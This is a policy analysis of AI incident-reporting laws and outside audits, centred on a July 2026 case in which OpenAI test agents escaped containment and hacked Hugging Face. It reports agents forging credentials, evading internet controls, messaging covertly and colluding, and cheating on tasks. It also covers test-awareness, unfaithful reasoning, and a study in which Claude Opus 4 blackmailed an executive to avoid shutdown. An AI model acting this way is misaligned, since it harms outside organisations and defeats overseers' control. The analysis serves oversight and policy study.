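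Illinois's incident-reporting duty appears to apply from 2027, though this is not certain. The enacted text applies the 2028 start date only to the framework and the audit, and its section on incidents gives no date. But Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, and the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028.

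The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't wait to finish its investigation. The Code's deadlines begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Signatories must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

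All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A company hacked by an AI agent could therefore report the incident itself, but it would first have to find out that an AI model was responsible.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have and tried to keep them off the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the tests.

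The first signs came in May, when agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

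About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. Many were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They began searching outside systems for solutions, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval, while others refused to take part.

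KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and publicly disclosed its role the next day.

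The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The company identified about 17,600 actions over five days but found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, which focuses on how the agents worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. This period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May and June or most of the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) bases its account of those signs on OpenAI's own technical report.

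### Did OpenAI have to report it?

**California.** At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. No death or injury has become public, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. If OpenAI had a duty to report, it would have to come from the rule on deception.

The case for applying that rule is stronger. The agents forged administrator credentials and used improvised channels to get around OpenAI's controls. The tests measured hacking skills and were not designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations probably would not apply. However, deceiving the developer was not among the four main patterns of misbehaviour OpenAI identified, which were cheating on tasks, persisting with impossible ones, communicating without permission and adopting one another's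 goals. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI published its full account. If the rule did apply, the report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked the attack to its tests.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI mentioned the incident in a confidential summary to the state.

Neither New York's law nor Illinois's had taken effect. Even if they had, they probably would not have required a report either, because both use California's definition of a critical safety incident. Their shorter reporting deadline applies only to such incidents.

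**The FRONTIER Act.** If the bill had been law and the model had used more than 10^26 operations in training, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack. Agents defeated the controls on their internet access and took actions that no human had directed, which fits any ordinary meaning of "loss of control". If the reporting period began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July. A regulator could argue that the period began in late May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge within a company starts the period.

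**The EU.** The attack was a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. If the Code covers the models involved, the first report was due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't cover the research model, but that argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun offering to selected partners in June. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, it probably had to report the model's involvement.

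Commission officials have said that OpenAI told them privately before the news became public, which would have been in time. It is not known whether the message contained everything the Code requires in a first report. According to Uuk, the Commission was still asking in November how many incidents there had been, so it apparently did not have a complete count.

**The US federal government.** OpenAI had no duty to report under Executive Order 14409, and the White House Accord did not yet exist.

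### California used a different law

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the claims described in press reports do not depend on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These laws long predate frontier AI and do not require 50 victims. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

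The investigation produced more information than SB 53's reporting rules had. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks on outsiders. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) adds that Bonta accuses the company of failing to give detailed information about dozens of the incidents.

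The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and it could not get one under SB 53's penalty clause. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities the state is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, but the court could count violations differently.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The point about other laboratories is fair, but it also supports a rule that applies to all of them.

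### Anthropic's models also attacked outsiders

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

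OpenAI's agents defeated barriers meant to contain them, whereas in Anthropic's case the people who set up the tests made mistakes that exposed real organisations. A developer could argue that a model following its instructions against the wrong target has not escaped anyone's control. That distinction would matter little to the victims, but it means that even the FRONTIER Act's broad wording might not cover the Anthropic incident.

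The EU Code avoids this problem because it requires a report on a serious cybersecurity breach regardless of the model's relationship to its developer. Anthropic also supplied Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to customers, so the argument about internal research models would help the company less. Anthropic told the Commission privately before going public, but its July disclosure does not show whether it told the Commission within five days of discovering the breaches.

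Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. California's law did not apply to either company's incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The companies paused voluntarily

OpenAI isolated the research model's weights. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

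OpenAI also now expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alarms, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, however, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

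OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

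These pauses took time and cost the companies money, and they show that companies can stop even in a competitive industry. But no American rule required them, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Under the EU Code, too, the company is the first to judge whether it must stop. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would let an American official make that decision if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

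### What the laws missed

The most obvious gap is that the state laws make death or injury a condition for reporting an escape. A report made after someone has been hurt helps the authorities respond, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. They can learn as much about whether a developer's controls work from an incident in which nobody was hurt.

If the requirement were removed, every unauthorised internet connection could count as loss of control. One company could then have to file dozens of urgent reports in a year, and officials might overlook the serious ones. A sensible compromise would be to require an immediate report when a model reaches systems outside the company or takes control of important systems inside it, and a regular list of smaller incidents. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches already comes close to covering the incidents that would need an immediate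 report.

Even with a well-designed trigger, a 72-hour reporting deadline can't help until someone at the developer understands what its model has done. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and the early signs in May never reached the right people.

The incident clauses in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also do not require a developer to warn an organisation that its model has attacked. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, but another company might consult its lawyers first. The victim needs the information most urgently, because it has to find out what the agents took and fix the weakness that let them in.

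Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. On 4 September Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). A pact might help in the short term, but these legislators can also propose changes to their own laws. In SB 53, deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" after "loss of control of a frontier model" would make an escape like the one in July reportable.

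## Who checks what the companies say?

Under every regime, developers test their own models, write their own reports and are the first to judge whether they have kept their promises. Several laws, bills and pledges add outside checks, which differ in what they examine.

The developer whose programming model broke into a small company's simulated network in 14% of attempts has a framework that requires extra safeguards only above 60%. An outside evaluator could repeat the test and might get a different figure. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied its own limit. Neither would necessarily ask whether 60% is a sensible limit. The EU's AI Office can raise that question itself, while in the United States only the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would require an outside organisation to answer it.

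| Check | What it examines | Who pays | Who sees the result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, external evaluators | The model | Not specified | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| Illinois, annual audit | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Developer | State and public, with redactions | From 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Whatever the client orders; the state approves the verifier | Client | Not specified | Voluntary; criteria due by January 2028 |
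| California, AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Auditors, through fees | The register is public; audit reports go to the client | From 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Compliance | Developer | Federal officials, participating states and the public, with redactions | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Whether safeguards are adequate | Developer | Commerce Department, at least if a catastrophe is imminent | Bill |
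| White House Accord, auditor | The company's internal controls | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Subjects agreed with the company | Sometimes the company, sometimes the evaluator | The company, then the public, with redactions | Voluntary pilots |

### External evaluators under the EU Code

The Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside tests only if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it estimates the risk.

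The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can do this work. A company that offered evaluators little time or poor access might find none willing, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the company had genuinely tried to find one. The Model Report must include any available reports from external evaluators, or explain why none took part, so the AI Office would at least know that the check was missing.

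### Illinois checks compliance

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's text bars the two from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

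The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The audit covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have, because the duty to report incidents is in another section of the act.

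Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the state the same copy. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to see the redacted parts. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would let them fix problems without having to publish them.

### California regulates the auditors

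California doesn't require developers to have an audit, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom approved SB 813, a law on auditors. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will approve "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The law expressly allows developers not to hire such an organization.

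Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Earlier drafts went much further. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

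According to a California Assembly analysis, a later draft would have set up a state commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The second would have helped verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. The final law includes neither standard and instead sets up working groups, which include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, to help identify existing standards. Approved verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

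AB 1405, a companion law, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final digest mentions such a ban only while the auditor is working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the client soon after giving it a favourable report.

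California's register will open a year after Illinois's first audits begin, so in 2028 a developer will have to rely on Illinois's general requirement that the auditor be competent and have worked with experts on frontier safety. Approval under SB 813 could become a convenient way to show that an auditor meets this requirement, if California approves any auditors in time.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

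The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would resemble the one in Illinois, but the licensed verifiers for the largest developers would have more power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

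This is a much greater responsibility than checking documents. The client would hire the verifier, and a referral could cost the client billions of dollars. The sponsors seem aware of this conflict of interest, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

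### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House Accord leaves each company to choose an external auditor or evaluator, and the administration hasn't explained how it will supervise the companies, the Associated Press reported. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could watch a model during training, question staff and investigate problems that never appear in the finished product.

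Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. A well-known example of the risk is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, and approved accounts that turned out to be false.

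In October Anthropic also gave six researchers from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, but still prefers the small team to none. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

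OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

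Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, because they give evaluators only what each assessment needs. The difference matters because an evaluator who has to ask for specific records can miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about, such as the agents' message board in May.

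### Who decides what becomes public?

Amodei said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

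Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

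Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. California's whistleblower rules protect reports to public authorities and to certain people within the company, so they probably don't protect an employee who confides in an outside evaluator.

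### What governments can check for themselves

A public body with enough staff could avoid some of these conflicts by testing the models itself. The US government does this with cars, crashing them into walls and publishing the results. CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI, has far fewer resources. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

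CAISI has also lost staff. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. The British institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they also worked on other parts of the AI Act and on promoting European AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with testing for systemic risks.

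Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model. The British institute has more experience, but it depends on invitations from companies, and it didn't get one for Claude Mythos 5.1. CAISI relies on agreements with the companies.

Government testers have nonetheless found things that developers had not published. In September 2025 the American centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In December the British institute reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, although its experts now needed hours instead of minutes to defeat the best safeguards. A company's own report on one model could not have shown that all the tested systems shared this weakness.

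The American public now learns less from such tests. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. The results of tests under Executive Order 14409 will probably stay secret too, because the benchmark is classified.

### Models that recognise a test

More money would not solve the technical problems. A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of conversations came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

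Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without being asked. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the test. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models are generally more capable, so evaluators can't assume that the problem has shrunk.

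### Reasoning that is harder to follow

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble. This is how investigators learned that one agent in the July attack had considered whether hacking an outside company was authorised. The method fails if the written reasoning leaves out what influenced the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

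A model's reasoning can also become less readable as developers change how they train the model. If they penalise it for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with researchers from several laboratories, warned that monitoring models by reading their reasoning was valuable but fragile. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same problem in November 2026, and Apollo's fourth question at OpenAI also concerns it.

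### Rare behaviour and long tasks

A dangerous act may be too rare for a test to catch. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If evaluators watch it carry out 1,000 tasks, the chance that they see nothing is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

Evaluators would probably report no attacks. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks, it would attack about 100 systems. Evaluators cannot afford to run enough ordinary tests to rule out such a risk, even if the model does not deceive them. They therefore also look for situations that make the behaviour more likely, but then they have to guess how often those situations occur in practice.

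Agents make this harder because they take many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods look only at the final result. Such a test would check that an agent booked the right flight, but miss that it used another customer's credit card. Someone has to examine the whole sequence of actions. For hundreds of agents working for days, that means reading an enormous amount of text, usually with the help of another AI model.

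Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that making results meaningful outside the test setting is very difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of interacting agents.

### Tests without agreed standards

Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. In July 2025 the British institute criticised studies of scheming. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute's main complaints were that many studies relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and exaggerated their results.

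One well-known experiment put models in charge of a fictional company's emails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to expose the affair. News reports often left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a deliberate demonstration of the risk. A demonstration can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but a regulator needs to know how likely the model is to do it.

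The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened one part of the criticism, because nobody had steered those agents towards hacking that company. But evaluators still have no standard method. Two competent teams could test the same model with different scenarios and reach opposite conclusions, and an auditor would have no agreed rule for deciding between them.

### Should audits be compulsory before there are enough auditors?

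Supporters of compulsory audits argue that voluntary ones are weak because the company can choose an evaluator it likes, narrow the subject, limit access or end the arrangement. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings risks losing its access. A legal duty to be audited doesn't remove this pressure, but it requires the company to hire an auditor and publish the result. Independent reviewers can also learn things from a company's own figures that the company did not state. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, METR calculated a more precise figure for the acceleration of AI research than the company had given.

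Opponents can reply that a bad audit is worse than none because it makes people feel safe. Few organisations can do these audits, most of them small non-profits, and nobody has settled how to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". If ten developers each needed a team of six auditors all year, the audits would require 60 specialists, whom the laboratories are also trying to hire. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants wrote those standards for other purposes.

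A legal duty would help create the missing profession, since few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register, and the upper figure equals CAISSI's whole budget.

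The objection is much stronger against judging whether a model is safe than against checking compliance. An ordinary auditor with some technical help can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who approved the release and whether the published figures match the records. The auditor can do this without solving the problem of models that recognise tests. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and the science doesn't yet support a precise answer. Illinois's audit is therefore realistic for 2028, while the bill's continuous assessment would at first depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

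Either kind of check would be more credible if the company did not choose who carried it out. The AI Office can already appoint its own experts. The Federation of American Scientists proposal for outside assessors of the classified cyber tests is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, assessors examine a product but government agencies make the final decision. From 2027, New York and Illinois will be able to charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. The two states could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign an auditor to each company, though their legislatures would probably have to amend the laws first.
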